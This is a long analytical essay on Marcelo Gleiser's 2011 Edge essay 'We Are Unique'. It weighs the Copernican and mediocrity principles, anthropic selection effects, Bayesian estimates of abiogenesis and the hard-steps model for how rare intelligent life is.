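# Marcelo Gleiser's "We Are Unique" and the limits of the Copernican principle

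## Gleiser's 2011 essay and the Copernican principle

"We Are Unique" is an essay that the physicist Marcelo Gleiser wrote in 2011 for Edge, a website where John Brockman puts a yearly question to scientists and other intellectuals. Gleiser argues that simple life may be common in the universe, that intelligent life is probably rare, and that human beings matter because they are rare and know that they are. He disputes the common view that humanity is nothing special because Copernicus removed Earth from the centre of the universe and later discoveries made its place seem even less special. People often call this view the Copernican principle, but the name covers several different claims, and much of the disagreement with Gleiser depends on which one a writer means.

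Gleiser was born in Rio de Janeiro in 1959 and has taught at Dartmouth College since 1991. He won the Templeton Prize in 2019 for work on how science, philosophy and religion bear on the search for meaning, and the 2011 essay is closer to that work than to his physics.

Edge's question that year was *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011). The psychologist Steven Pinker suggested it, and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist with a Nobel prize in economics, advised on how to present it. The question drew on the intelligence researcher James Flynn's idea of a "shorthand abstraction", a scientific concept that has entered ordinary language and gives people a template for thinking. Flynn's examples include "placebo" and "random sample". The site lists 165 contributors.

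Gleiser's entry fits this brief a little oddly, because "we are unique" is a conclusion about a single case, not an idea that anyone can apply to new cases every day, like that of a random sample. Gleiser also writes in his opening paragraph that the right concept "must make it clear that we matter". This doesn't refute him, but it means he made the conclusion about value one of his criteria for choosing the concept.

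### The argument in steps

In *We Are Unique*, Gleiser (2011) uses "intelligent life" to mean minds with self-awareness and the ability to develop advanced technology, which involves transforming materials into new devices, not just using what is at hand. This definition excludes clever animals such as crows and dolphins.

1. The laws of physics and chemistry are the same across the universe.
2. Simple life is therefore probably common. Single-celled life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of conditions settling down, and extremophiles (organisms that live in extreme heat, cold, acid or radiation) show how tough it is once it exists.
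3. Complexity and intelligence do not follow automatically from simple life. Natural selection favours whatever survives in the present environment and has no direction towards cleverness. Gleiser lists the transitions that led to humans, among them complex cells, multicellular bodies, sexual reproduction and mammals, and calls none of them obvious.
4. Earth has unusual features that complex life seems to have needed: a lasting oxygen-rich atmosphere, a single large moon that steadies the planet's tilt, an ozone layer and magnetic field that block radiation, plate tectonics that regulate carbon dioxide, and a fairly quiet sun.
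5. Any other minds are so far away that for practical purposes we are alone.
6. So we are rare.
7. So we matter.

Gleiser's first step is his opponents' usual reason for expecting life everywhere, but he accepts it only as far as microbes. The case for rarity rests on the third and fourth steps, which are independent of each other because intelligence could be a fluke even on a perfect planet, or nearly certain on the few planets that are good enough. The fourth step is close to the Rare Earth hypothesis, Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's claim that microbes may be common but complex life needs an unusual planet. The last step, from "rare" to "matters", needs a premise about value that astronomy and biology cannot supply, and Gleiser does not state one.

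### Unique, rare, alone

The title runs together three claims that can come apart.

The claim that humans are unique is close to a truism. In a later article, *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe* (2025), Gleiser argues that no two worlds can share the same history and chemistry, so every planet, moon and asteroid is unique, and that evolution on another world would always take a different turn. He concludes that "we are the only humans in the universe", which is very likely true. But the same reasoning applies to the lobster, Gleiser's own example of a creature nobody could have predicted, and to every rock in the asteroid belt, so uniqueness cannot be what makes humans important.

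How rare intelligent life is depends on how often minds of the kind Gleiser describes arise, which is an empirical question. Humans could be unique even if such minds arise all the time, as long as none of the others looks or thinks like a human.

Being alone for practical purposes is mostly a matter of distance. The nearest star system is 4.2 light years away, and Gleiser estimates that our fastest spacecraft would take roughly 80,000 years to get there. We could be this isolated even if civilisations were numerous. The astrophysicist Mario Livio, in *How Far Should We Take Our Cosmic Humility?* (2023), puts the number of galaxies in the observable universe at a trillion or more. If each contained exactly one civilisation, there would be a trillion or more civilisations, none close enough to visit another.

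In 2011 Gleiser argues that other minds would be too remote to matter. He then makes the stronger assumption that only humans are aware of "what it means to be alive", and concludes that this gives us a new kind of cosmic centrality. But a civilisation too far away to talk to would still have that awareness. Practical isolation may well support the thought that nobody else will sort out our future for us, which is how Gleiser uses it in 2025. It does not support "we matter because we are rare", so that conclusion has to rest on the third and fourth steps.

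### What people mean by the Copernican principle

The essay's stated opponent is "Copernicanism", which Gleiser defines as the idea that our importance shrinks as our knowledge of the universe grows. He did not invent this opponent. The musician Brian Eno, answering the same Edge question, told just such a story, in which Copernicus and then Darwin left humanity "cut down to size". Livio tells a longer one: Harlow Shapley found that the solar system lies in the outskirts of the Milky Way, Edwin Hubble showed that there are other galaxies, and cosmologists have since worked out that ordinary matter makes up no more than 5 percent of the universe's mass and energy. (Both of them find consolation in it. Eno thinks we gained a place in a vast and beautiful drama, and Livio points out that every demotion was also a discovery.)

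Copernicanism in this sense is a claim about importance, which telescopes cannot measure. Astronomers and philosophers usually mean something else by the Copernican principle, which has at least three versions.

**Earth is not central.** This narrow version of the principle concerns only location. *Dark energy, gravitation and the Copernican principle* (2009) uses it when stating that we do not live at a special place, the centre of the universe. Gleiser accepts it without reservation. In *What does the Copernican principle say about life in the universe?* (2021), an essay for the website Big Think, he calls the astronomical part of the principle solid and adds that Copernicus wanted to show only that Earth is not central. Hardly anyone disagrees, partly because so little depends on it. In *Spacetime Models for Cosmology* (2025), the philosopher James Owen Weatherall remarks that it is unclear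 what would follow if Earth were in a privileged place, or what follows from its not being in one.

One version of the Copernican principle says that Earth and its observers are typical. Cosmologists need this version because they see the universe from one place, and they can infer what the whole looks like only if the view from here is fairly representative. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) treats this assumption as a "regulative principle", a rule that inquirers adopt because the inquiry needs it, even though it could be false. Other writers extend the assumption to observers' experience. In *Solar Hegemony* (2025), a paper on why we orbit a sun-like star and not one of the far more numerous red dwarfs, the principle is that our experience should be a representative sample of the experience of all observers.

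The stretched form requires us to say what we are a sample of, a difficulty that the cosmologists' form mostly avoids. Philosophers call the set that a case is assumed to be typical of its reference class. Ours might be all planets, all inhabited planets, or all intelligent species. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, point out that Earth is an ordinary member of some such sets and an unusual member of others. It is one of a great many rocky planets, but its star is of an uncommon type. Calling Earth typical of planets that resemble it is true but uninformative. There is also an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can gather evidence only where observers exist. We were bound to find ourselves on a planet that can support us, however few such planets there are.

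**Life and intelligence are common.** This version extends the Copernican principle beyond astronomy. Writers on astrobiology often call it the principle of mediocrity. It assumes that a thing we observe is typical of its kind, and infers from the existence of life on Earth that life is common. *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* (2024) adopts it openly, postulating that Earth, "and thus its life", holds no privileged position in the galaxy or beyond. The paper illustrates the idea with an imaginary census in which the most widespread form of life occupies 80 million worlds and a random draw will most probably turn up that form. The paper grants that the census numbers are arbitrary. The example therefore shows how to reason about typical life only once we know how much life there is, which nobody does.

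The weak point in this argument is the inference from an ordinary Earth to ordinary life. Astronomers call a planet "Earth-like" if it has roughly Earth's size and mass and lies in its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which any surface water could be liquid. Such a planet may still be sterile. Whether life arises there depends on abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, and we can't infer how probable that is from a planet's size and orbit. Gleiser made this objection explicitly only in 2021, when he called the inference a "massive non sequitur" in a second Big Think essay. In 2011 he granted that single-celled life should exist elsewhere, but he did not grant the same for minds.

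Weatherall, drawing on joint work with Chris Smeenk, distinguishes further principles that are "Copernican" in spirit, two of which help clarify Gleiser's position. The first, which they name Aristotle's Principle, is that the laws of physics we discover locally apply elsewhere in the universe. Gleiser's argument starts from this principle, so he is a Copernican in this sense even though he attacks Copernicanism in another. The second, the "law of large volumes", is that local chance processes have the same statistical character everywhere, so sufficiently large regions resemble one another. Applied to life, it would suggest that intelligence arises about as often in one large region of the universe as in another. It would leave open whether that is a million times per galaxy or once in a thousand galaxies, so Gleiser can accept both principles and still think that intelligent life is rare.

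### Four rival answers

Four other contributors to the 2011 question wrote on nearly the same subject. Only one plainly contradicts Gleiser on a matter of fact, though all four seem to at first glance.

Gleiser could accept most of *The Mediocrity Principle*, by the biologist PZ Myers, although its title is the most opposed to his on the list. Myers's principle is that "you aren't special": natural laws apply everywhere without exemptions, chance supplies the variety, and nobody planned the result. He makes no claim that life is common. He recommends the principle mainly as a method, which is to look for general rules first and for quirks and exceptions afterwards. Both men call humanity an accident, and Myers offers a thought experiment that makes the same point as Gleiser's third step. If humans had died out 100,000 years ago, he writes, some other species would be prospering in our place,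 most likely without taking our "intelligence-driven technological path".

Myers denies that this planet is privileged in any unique way, while Gleiser calls it very special. These claims are about different things, since Myers is ruling out a purpose behind the planet and Gleiser is describing its moon, magnetic field and plate tectonics. Their main disagreement is about what significance an accident has. Gleiser considers a rare accident "thus not pointless", whereas Myers argues that we should stop considering things cosmically important because they are accidental.

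Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Copernican Principle*, applies the typicality version to place, time and scale. We live in the outskirts of our galaxy, and we are far larger than molecules and far smaller than most of the cosmos. For time, he borrows a method from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in the wall's existence, which gave a 50 percent chance that it fell in the middle half. In that case, the wall's remaining time would be between a third of its age and three times its age, or about 2.7 to 24 years. It came down 20 years later. Arbesman says that Gott correctly estimated when it would fall, which overstates the result, given how wide the range is.

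Arbesman's claim that we are not in a "special or favorable place of any sort" conflicts with Gleiser's fourth step, that Earth is a favourable place. Gleiser has the stronger argument here. Observers have to live somewhere that suits observers, so we should expect a favourable location, and finding one doesn't count against the location version of the Copernican principle. As Arbesman reports it, Gott's principle also makes an exemption, since it holds that nothing marks us out in time *other than* the fact that we are intelligent observers. Gleiser's whole case falls within that exemption. Arbesman reaches nearly the same conclusion as Gleiser, that we are, as far as we know, the only species able to recognise its place in the universe, and so not so insignificant after all.

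The physicist Sean Carroll's answer was *The Pointless Universe*. Carroll holds that the world consists of things that obey rules, with no goal, and that our brains did not develop because something was guiding life towards intelligence. Gleiser likewise criticizes biological teleology, the idea that the purpose of life is to produce minds. But Carroll thinks that purpose and meaning are "things we create", not features of the world that we discover, while Gleiser wants modern science itself to show that we are not pointless. If Carroll is right, the rarity of intelligence can at most be something we choose to care about, and we would be just as free to find our lives meaningful in a crowded universe.

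The geneticist Craig Venter (2011) answered with *We Are Not Alone In The Universe*. He starts from the same evidence as Gleiser, microbes that survive boiling heat, strong acid and intense radiation, and expects to find microbial life within our own solar system, particularly on Mars. He then takes the step that Gleiser refuses, arguing that because the universe is young, "wherever we find microbial life there will be intelligent life in the future". He offers no mechanism for this and no evidence beyond the time available. Gleiser mocks exactly this "wait long enough" reasoning. Venter denies that intelligence is a fluke, but because his claim is about the future, it does not strictly rule out that intelligence is rare now and that we are among the first.

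Venter also argued from the number of planets, citing an estimate by the astronomer Dimitar Sasselov of about 100,000 Earths and super-Earths (somewhat larger rocky worlds) in our galaxy. In 2025, Gleiser put the number of planets with roughly Earth's mass and radius at about thirty billion, some two billion of them around sun-like stars. That was some 300,000 times Sasselov's estimate, but Gleiser still declined to conclude that any of them was inhabited.

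## What life on Earth can tell us about life elsewhere

In two essays for Big Think in September and October 2021, Gleiser explained why he does not take that step. In the September essay, he compares a scientific principle to a lamppost because it helps researchers decide where to look next. Such a principle generalises from limited observations, and researchers keep it only while it survives testing. Gleiser thinks the belief in abundant life never qualified as such a principle. He traces the belief less to Copernicus, who was working out the order of the planets from their orbital periods, than to Giordano Bruno, who speculated that every star was a sun with inhabited planets. He adds that if we went only by the planets of our solar system, we would have to call Earth exceptional.

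### When mediocrity is a fair assumption

The October essay, *The mediocrity of the mediocrity principle*, grants that the principle is sound in the right setting. For example, if someone draws a red ball from a bag of coloured balls without looking, red is more likely to be a common colour in the bag than a rare one.

Gleiser's astronomical example of a fair use is Christiaan Huygens's 17th-century estimate of the distance to Sirius. Huygens assumed that Sirius gives off as much light as the sun, calculated how far away the sun would have to be to look that faint, and got roughly 28,000 times the distance from Earth to the sun. The true figure is about twenty times larger, partly because Sirius is much more luminous than the sun. The assumption was still a reasonable starting point because astronomers could see thousands of stars and had some reason to think the sun was one of them, and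 their successors could correct the estimate by measuring the distance in other ways.

We have closely studied only one planet to learn how common life is, and we have no independent method to check an estimate based on it. The large number of planets doesn't settle the question, because we don't know what fraction of them have life. If one in a thousand of the thirty billion Earth-sized planets in our galaxy has life, thirty million of them do. If the fraction is one in a trillion, Earth is very probably the only one in the galaxy.

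Gleiser also asks, if our planet and its life are so trivial as to be mediocre, "why respect either?" (quoted on the website Mind Matters, 2021). This objection gives us a reason to hope the principle is false, but no evidence that it is.

### Carter's selection effect

Even a sample of one provides some evidence, just as drawing a single red ball from an urn raises the odds that the others are red. Gleiser's objection that we lack data therefore leaves his opponents with a weak argument. But even that argument fails, because Earth is not a random sample.

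The physicist Brandon Carter made the general point in Cracow in September 1973, at a symposium honouring Copernicus's 500th birthday, according to George Ellis's *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences"* (2011). The 1974 paper based on the talk, *Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology*, presents Carter's idea as a reaction against "exaggerated subservience to the 'Copernican principle'". Carter wrote that people had stretched Copernicus's lesson about location into the "most questionable dogma" that our situation cannot be privileged in any sense. But observers need particular temperatures and chemistry, which do not exist everywhere or at all times. Observers should therefore expect to see only what is compatible with their being there to see it, a rule Carter called the anthropic principle.

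Brandon Carter's examples in 1974 came from cosmology. Paul Dirac had noticed that the age of the universe, in suitable units, roughly matches a number calculated from the strength of gravity, and he proposed that gravity weakens over time, which would preserve the match. Robert Dicke explained the match without any change in gravity. Observers can exist only after some stars have made the heavier elements and before most stars have burned out, so they will find the universe about as old as a typical star's lifetime. Because that lifetime depends on the strength of gravity, ordinary physics predicts that any observers will see the match.

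Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, applied the same reasoning to life. Suppose wheat is disappearing from a barn, and the culprits are either mostly mice or almost entirely rats. Catching a mouse in a mousetrap is poor evidence for mice, because a mousetrap would hardly ever catch a rat. Similarly, suppose life is either common on habitable planets or very rare. The first habitable planet we examine is our own, and it has life under either hypothesis, because otherwise we would not be examining it. Finding life here therefore has probability 1 under both hypotheses and doesn't change their relative odds. Carter credits Francis Crick with describing the mistake of counting it as evidence for common life, under the name "the statistical fallacy", in 1981. Finding life on a second, randomly chosen planet would be evidence that life is common.

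Carter saw this as a departure from Copernicus. The philosopher Roush (2003), in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*, argues that the weak anthropic principle, the version used here, is an instance of Copernicanism. This argument has some merit, because Copernicus explained the planets' apparent backward loops by the observer's motion, and Carter likewise asks how much of what we observe depends on where we must be to observe it.

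### How much our existence rules out

Carter's conclusion needs one small amendment, because our existence counts as evidence against the hypothesis that life is so rare that nobody should have expected it anywhere. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) work out how strong that evidence is in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*.

In one thought experiment, a reasoner called Alice lives in a universe with N suitable sites, each with a chance p of producing observers. If the universe ends up with M observers, the chance that one of them has exactly Alice's memories grows in proportion to M. If we are equally likely to hear from any observer, the chance that we hear from Alice is 1/M. M cancels when the two are multiplied, so the evidence does not favor a crowded universe over a nearly empty one. Alice learns only that there is at least one observer, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

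For a million sites the numbers are as follows.

| Chance of observers at each site | Expected sites with observers | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Our existence is only weak evidence for a universe with a thousand inhabited sites over one where we should expect a single site, favoring it by about 1.6 to 1. It is strong evidence only against the bottom row. The figure of a million sites is an illustration. With N sites, the cut-off for p is roughly one in N, so in a large universe p can be extremely small without making our existence surprising.

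This calculation treats Alice as a draw from some set of observers, which raises the reference class problem again. Brewer and colleagues argue that much of the trouble comes from asking about head counts instead of proportions. Say Alice was born in Wales. If we treat her as a draw from Wales and the United States together, her birth favours hypotheses on which the Welsh are a large share of their combined population. If we treat her as a draw from the United Kingdom and North America, the formula changes and the answer seems to change too. But the Welsh share of that larger population is the British share of it multiplied by the Welsh share of the British. Alice's birth is evidence about all of these proportions, and the choice of set mostly determines which one we write down.

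They add a condition, which is that the set has to be at least as wide as the question. This explains what goes wrong with mediocrity about life. We can treat Earth as a draw from the planets that have observers, and so learn a little about what such planets are usually like. We can't treat it as a draw from all rocky planets, and that is the draw we would need in order to learn how many of them are inhabited. (The treatment of reference classes is informal so far. The paper leaves the full theory to later work.)

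### Life's early start

In 2011, Gleiser argued that simple life is probably common, partly because life appeared so early on Earth. Carter's argument concerns the bare fact that we exist, so it does not undermine this additional evidence.

A simple model gives a sense of its weight. Let r be the rate of abiogenesis, the average number of origins per billion years on a planet like the early Earth. Let t be the time life took to appear, say 0.5 billion years, and T the deadline by which it had to appear. The likelihood of a given rate is then

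L = r·exp(−r·t) / (1 − exp(−r·T)).

The numerator is the probability density for a first origin of life at time t. The denominator is the probability that life starts before the deadline T, and we divide by it because we would not be here if life had not started. For T we can use 4.5 billion years, the time up to the present, or 10 billion years, roughly the sun's normal lifetime.

The best-fitting rate is about 2 per billion years, where L is 0.74. As r shrinks towards zero, L levels off at 1/T, which is 0.22 for the shorter deadline and 0.10 for the longer one. This is because if life starts very rarely, but we know it did start, it is equally likely to have started at any point before the deadline. Starting in the first ninth of 4.5 billion years would take some luck, but not very much. The best rate therefore beats a near-zero rate by only about 3 to 1 or 7 to 1, and even these ratios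 overstate the case for a high rate, because the best rate is chosen after seeing the date. One origin per trillion years and one per trillion trillion years fit the early date equally well.

The right conclusion then depends on the prior, the probability a person gave each hypothesis before looking at the date. Someone who started at even odds between the two rates ends up between 77 and 88 percent confident in the fast one. A chemist who thought the odds were 1,000 to 1 against easy abiogenesis would still think they were well over 100 to 1 against.

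A prior can also shape a result without researchers noticing. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of life arising on an Earth-like planet is above 13 percent. Gleiser himself relied on this figure in *The Chirality Of Life* (2008), written with Sara Walker. Earlier that year, in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) had traced the result to an unintended assumption that all probabilities from 0 to 100 percent were equally likely. This seemingly neutral assumption gives the range from 49 to 51 percent as much weight as the range from 0 to 2 percent, and almost no weight to probabilities near one in a million. It also assigns an 87 percent chance to values above 13 percent before any evidence is considered.

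Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, tested the point with three priors, which spread belief evenly over possible rates, over possible waiting times, and over orders of magnitude. The first favours common life in advance and the second favours rare life, and in both cases the conclusion almost exactly matched the assumption. The evidence made a visible difference only with the third, which they consider the best expression of ignorance. Even then, their optimistic scenario left a 12 percent chance that the rate is below one per billion years, and that chance rises if the prior includes still lower rates.

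They also showed that the inference depends heavily on how long evolution takes to produce observers. If observers cannot appear until three billion years after life begins, then any observers on a planet of Earth's age will find that life there began early, however rare life is. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, inferred this time together with the rate of abiogenesis instead of assuming a value for it. He compared two extremes, a typically rapid origin of life and a typically slow one, and derived a minimum for the odds in favour of the rapid one. When life starts early enough, the minimum is T/(2t), where T is now the span over which Earth can support intelligent life, about 5.3 billion years. The factor of 2 arises because slow evolution already favours early starts, which makes an early start weaker evidence for a rapid origin.

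| Estimate | Time from habitable conditions to first sign of life | Odds, fast to slow |
|---|---|---|
| Spiegel and Turner, conservative | 0.8 billion years | 1.1 to 1 |
| Spiegel and Turner, optimistic | 0.2 billion years | 15 to 1 |
| Kipping, undisputed microfossils | 0.94 billion years | at least 2.8 to 1 |
| Kipping, disputed carbon in zircon crystals | 0.30 billion years | at least 8.7 to 1 |

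In 2024 Moody and colleagues used genetic comparisons to date the last universal common ancestor, the organism from which all known life descends, to 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put this date into the same formula and got odds of 13 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence. The odds stay at about 11 to 1 or higher regardless of how long the biosphere is assumed to last.

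This is the best case anyone has made for the premise Gleiser held in 2011, but it supports less than the title may suggest. The odds don't depend on what we assume about rates within each hypothesis, but we can't draw a conclusion from them until we decide how plausible the two hypotheses were to begin with. The chemist above would still be at 77 to 1 against. Kipping also cautions that the new date may be wrong and that Earth's early conditions may be incredibly rare. Spiegel and Turner point out that if the rate differs from planet to planet, observers will tend to find themselves where it is high. Because of this selection effect, Earth's rate may be a poor guide to the average.

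Brewer and colleagues have since shown that the competing formulas are compatible. The 3 to 1 answer is based only on the early date, with our presence today taken as given. The 7 to 1 answer is also based on observers having appeared this early in a ten-billion-year window. Both are correct for the evidence they include, and neither rules out that life is very rare.

### Whitmire's objection

Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, disputes the view that the bare existence of life on Earth is uninformative. Whitmire argues that Carter mishandled "old evidence", meaning facts we already knew when we framed the hypothesis. If a known fact always had probability 1, no known fact could ever support a theory. Yet the shift in Mercury's orbit supported Einstein's theory of gravity even though it was already known. The remedy is to use the probability the evidence had before it came about.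 For example, if a coin was fair, three heads in a row had a probability of one in eight before the tosses, even though we have now seen them.

So Whitmire goes back to the time before life, when Earth was one lifeless planet among others like it. He argues that the typical time for abiogenesis depends on chemistry, while the time a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star. Unrelated timescales seldom come out close together: of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides, only 38 have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. Abiogenesis should therefore be either much faster than the habitable period or much slower. If it is fast, life on Earth had a probability near 1, and if it is slow, less than a tenth. With equal priors, the fast hypothesis gets a probability above 0.91. (He agrees that life's early date cannot establish this on its own.)

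Whitmire is right about old evidence, but Carter's argument depends on a selection effect, not on the evidence being old. Someone tossing a coin would have noticed tails, but nobody would have been around to notice a lifeless Earth. We also singled out Earth after life had started here. If a million planets each have a one-in-a-million chance of life, a planet named in advance will almost certainly stay lifeless, but there is a 63 percent chance that life starts on at least one of them, and any observers who evolve there will find life on their own planet.

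Whitmire's most persuasive analogy is conception. Your existence is evidence that your parents were not using contraception, with a probability of 0.99 on his figures. That seems correct, because both kinds of couple exist in our world and far more people come from couples who conceived easily. Under the hypotheses about abiogenesis, however, it is either easy on all Earth-like planets or hard on all of them. Whitmire also offers a version in which conception is easy or hard for humans in general. This fits better, but the inference is less intuitive. If conception were nearly impossible, the few people who existed could all use his argument to conclude, wrongly, that it was easy.

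Brewer and colleagues identify a problem with this reasoning. If Alice leaves out the step in which she is drawn from all observers, the likelihood is directly proportional to p. Starting from a prior spread over orders of magnitude, she becomes 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable sites, even though she is in a jail cell with no astronomical data. Philosophers call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. Brewer and colleagues are criticizing a method of Radford Neal's, but Whitmire's likelihood has the same feature. Some philosophers accept the consequence, so the objection isn't decisive, but this does seem a lot to conclude from so little evidence.

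Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, build on Whitmire. They calculate the minimum number of communicating civilisations a theory must predict in the observable universe for our existence not to be a fluke, and get 0.051 at 95 percent confidence. Below that number, the chance of even one civilisation is under 5 percent. They then take a wide range of published guesses about the number of civilisations, discard everything below the limit, and find that 97.6 percent of what remains predicts more than one. If the expected number is exactly 1, which they treat as a cautious baseline, the chance that another civilisation exists is 42 percent.

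The limit itself comes from the same formula as Alice's, so it doesn't need Whitmire's premise, which Baak and Snoek admit is disputed. It does assume that the observable universe contains all the sites that count. Baak and Snoek reject a limit based on our galaxy alone because other galaxies offered chances too. By the same reasoning, regions beyond our view should count if they exist, and then the expected number within view could be far below 0.051 without making our existence surprising. The 97.6 percent also depends heavily on their starting guesses.

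### From "probably common" to "no life metric"

In a Big Think essay written after his book *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe*, Gleiser no longer says that simple life is probably common. He writes that we don't really know what life is or how it emerged here, and so "We have no life metric", meaning no way to quantify how often life occurs. This fits the evidence better than his 2011 essay did, because a factor of 3, or even 13, in favour of rapid abiogenesis cannot determine a frequency that might lie anywhere across twenty orders of magnitude.

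Gleiser goes on to say that if we give up the Copernican argument for abundant life, "we must also accept our cosmic loneliness", and he calls Earth "a rare oasis". Neither conclusion follows from giving up that argument. "Rare" is as much a claim about frequency as "common" is, and someone without a life metric can't justify either. Perhaps Gleiser means only that we should act as if nobody else were there, since we have found no one so far. That would be a sensible policy, but not an estimate of how common life is.

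A second, independent origin of life would begin to supply the missing metric. Spiegel and Turner explain that it would avoid the selection effect Carter described, because our existence requires a planet with life but doesn't require life to have begun a second time, on Earth or elsewhere in the galaxy. In their model, such a find would make very low rates of life's emergence much less probable. Microbes on Mars would count only if life had not spread from one planet to the other, because a shared origin would still be a single example.

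## The case that complex and intelligent life is rare

Even if microbes are common, intelligent life could be rare because evolution seldom produces it from microbes, or because few planets have the conditions for it to evolve. Gleiser relies on both arguments. The evidence for the first comes mainly from the timing and frequency of a few transitions in the history of life.

### When the transitions happened

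In the 2011 essay, Gleiser writes that after the first single-celled life there was "nothing more for 3 billion years". This is true only if one doesn't count eukaryotes, the complex cells that keep their DNA in a nucleus and make up all animals, plants and fungi. In the lecture *From Cosmos to Intelligent Life*, Gleiser (2012) dates these cells to about 2 billion years ago, only 1.5 billion years after the earliest life for which he finds the evidence convincing. He dates multicellular organisms to about 1 billion years ago and simple animals to 600 million.

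Later work suggests that complex cells evolved in stages over hundreds of millions of years. When a gene duplicates, the two copies slowly accumulate differences, which give a rough measure of how long ago they split. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, applied this method to 135 gene families. They concluded that the host cell was already developing an internal skeleton, membranes and a nucleus between 3.0 and 2.25 billion years ago, and that it took in the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the cell's power supply, about 2.2 billion years ago. They dated the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes to between 1.8 and 1.67 billion years ago.

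A cell that evolved over a billion years looks less like the product of one improbable accident, although the capture of the mitochondrion could still have been a fluke. *Eukaryogenesis*, a reply to this work, objects that the work bases a great deal on one type of analysis and that it is too early to discard models in which the mitochondrion came first. If those models are right, most of the cell's complexity could evolve only after one unusual merger, which would better support Gleiser's argument.

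Multicellularity is a poor candidate for a rare step. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* (Miao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes chains of cells, some with 20 or more, that are over 600 million years older than Gleiser's date. *Decimetre-scale multicellular eukaryotes* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) reports fossils up to 30 centimetres long that are nearly as old. Multicellular life has also evolved more than 40 separate times. Multicellular life with specialised tissues has evolved less often, but Miao and colleagues still count six or seven origins.

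The origin of sexual reproduction is harder to date. The usual evidence is a fossil red alga. Older work dates it to 1.2 billion years ago, and *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* dates it to 1.05 billion. But sex may have arisen along with complex cells, in which case Gleiser counts one transition twice in his list.

### Would evolution do it again?

Gleiser argues in the lecture that if we rewound Earth's history and changed a few major geological events, life would have developed very differently. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that intelligence is rare. If we reran a lottery, someone else would probably win, but there would still be a winner. Gleiser acknowledges that even if life as we know it here cannot be replicated, we must still ask whether intelligence is "a reproducible feature of life".

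The biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated how rare intelligent life is in a newsletter in 1995. Guillermo Lemarchand, who organised the exchange, later republished it in Spanish as *El debate entre Ernst Mayr y Carl Sagan* (2010). Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have lived on Earth and that only one acquired the kind of intelligence needed for a civilisation, whereas eyes evolved independently many times. He concluded that high intelligence is either not favoured by natural selection or extraordinarily hard to acquire.

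Sagan replied that the search is for any creature that can build and operate a radio telescope, whatever its shape or chemistry, and not for humans in particular. Each evolutionary path to such a creature may be very improbable, but there may be so many paths that the total probability is substantial.

Mayr's figure is also weaker evidence for rarity than it seems. If every species had a one in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, a planet with 50 billion species would produce one on average. We need the chance per planet, which we can't get by counting species. Sagan argued similarly that if we can extrapolate from Earth at all, we should expect each planet full of species to produce a civilisation well before its star dies. But this inference fails too, because of the selection effect that Carter described.

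Animals outside our own line of descent are better evidence, since our existence doesn't depend on crows or octopuses being clever. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, point out that both use tools, and that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny worm. So evolution has produced problem-solving brains more than once. The fact that only one species has developed advanced technology is weaker evidence that doing so is hard than it seems. Humans have had such technology for a very short time, and the first species to develop it would find no others even if several were going to develop it later. The first species might also prevent the others from doing so, as modern humans may have done to the Neanderthals.

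### Carter's hard steps

Brandon Carter used timing alone to try to estimate how difficult it is for intelligence to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into the Sun's roughly 10-billion-year life. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence seems unrelated to how long a star lasts, so the two are unlikely to be nearly equal. If evolution typically needed far less time, we should have appeared much earlier. Carter therefore inferred that it typically needs far more, and that observers exist only on the rare planets where intelligence evolved unusually fast.

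He attributed the long wait to hard steps, which are transitions expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) compares them to rolling two sixes in a row, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose a step happens at an average rate λ, and λ is so low that the chance of its happening within the habitable window T is only about λT. For n such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all is roughly

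P ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ · Tⁿ / n!

The chance therefore grows as Tⁿ. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to produce observers.

On the few planets where all n steps happen in time, the steps fall at random points in the window. They divide it into n + 1 gaps, including the time left over at the end, and the average gap is T/(n + 1). This average does not depend on the steps' rates, so a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years takes as long, on average, as one with an expected wait of 100 trillion years on the planets where both happen in time. For n = 5 and T = 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years.

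Carter originally proposed only one or two hard steps because he thought Earth had about 5 billion habitable years left. Climate modelling has since lowered that figure to about 1 billion, because the brightening sun will make Earth too hot. He therefore raised his estimate to between four and eight steps, with a best fit of five if life began on Earth and six if it began on Mars.

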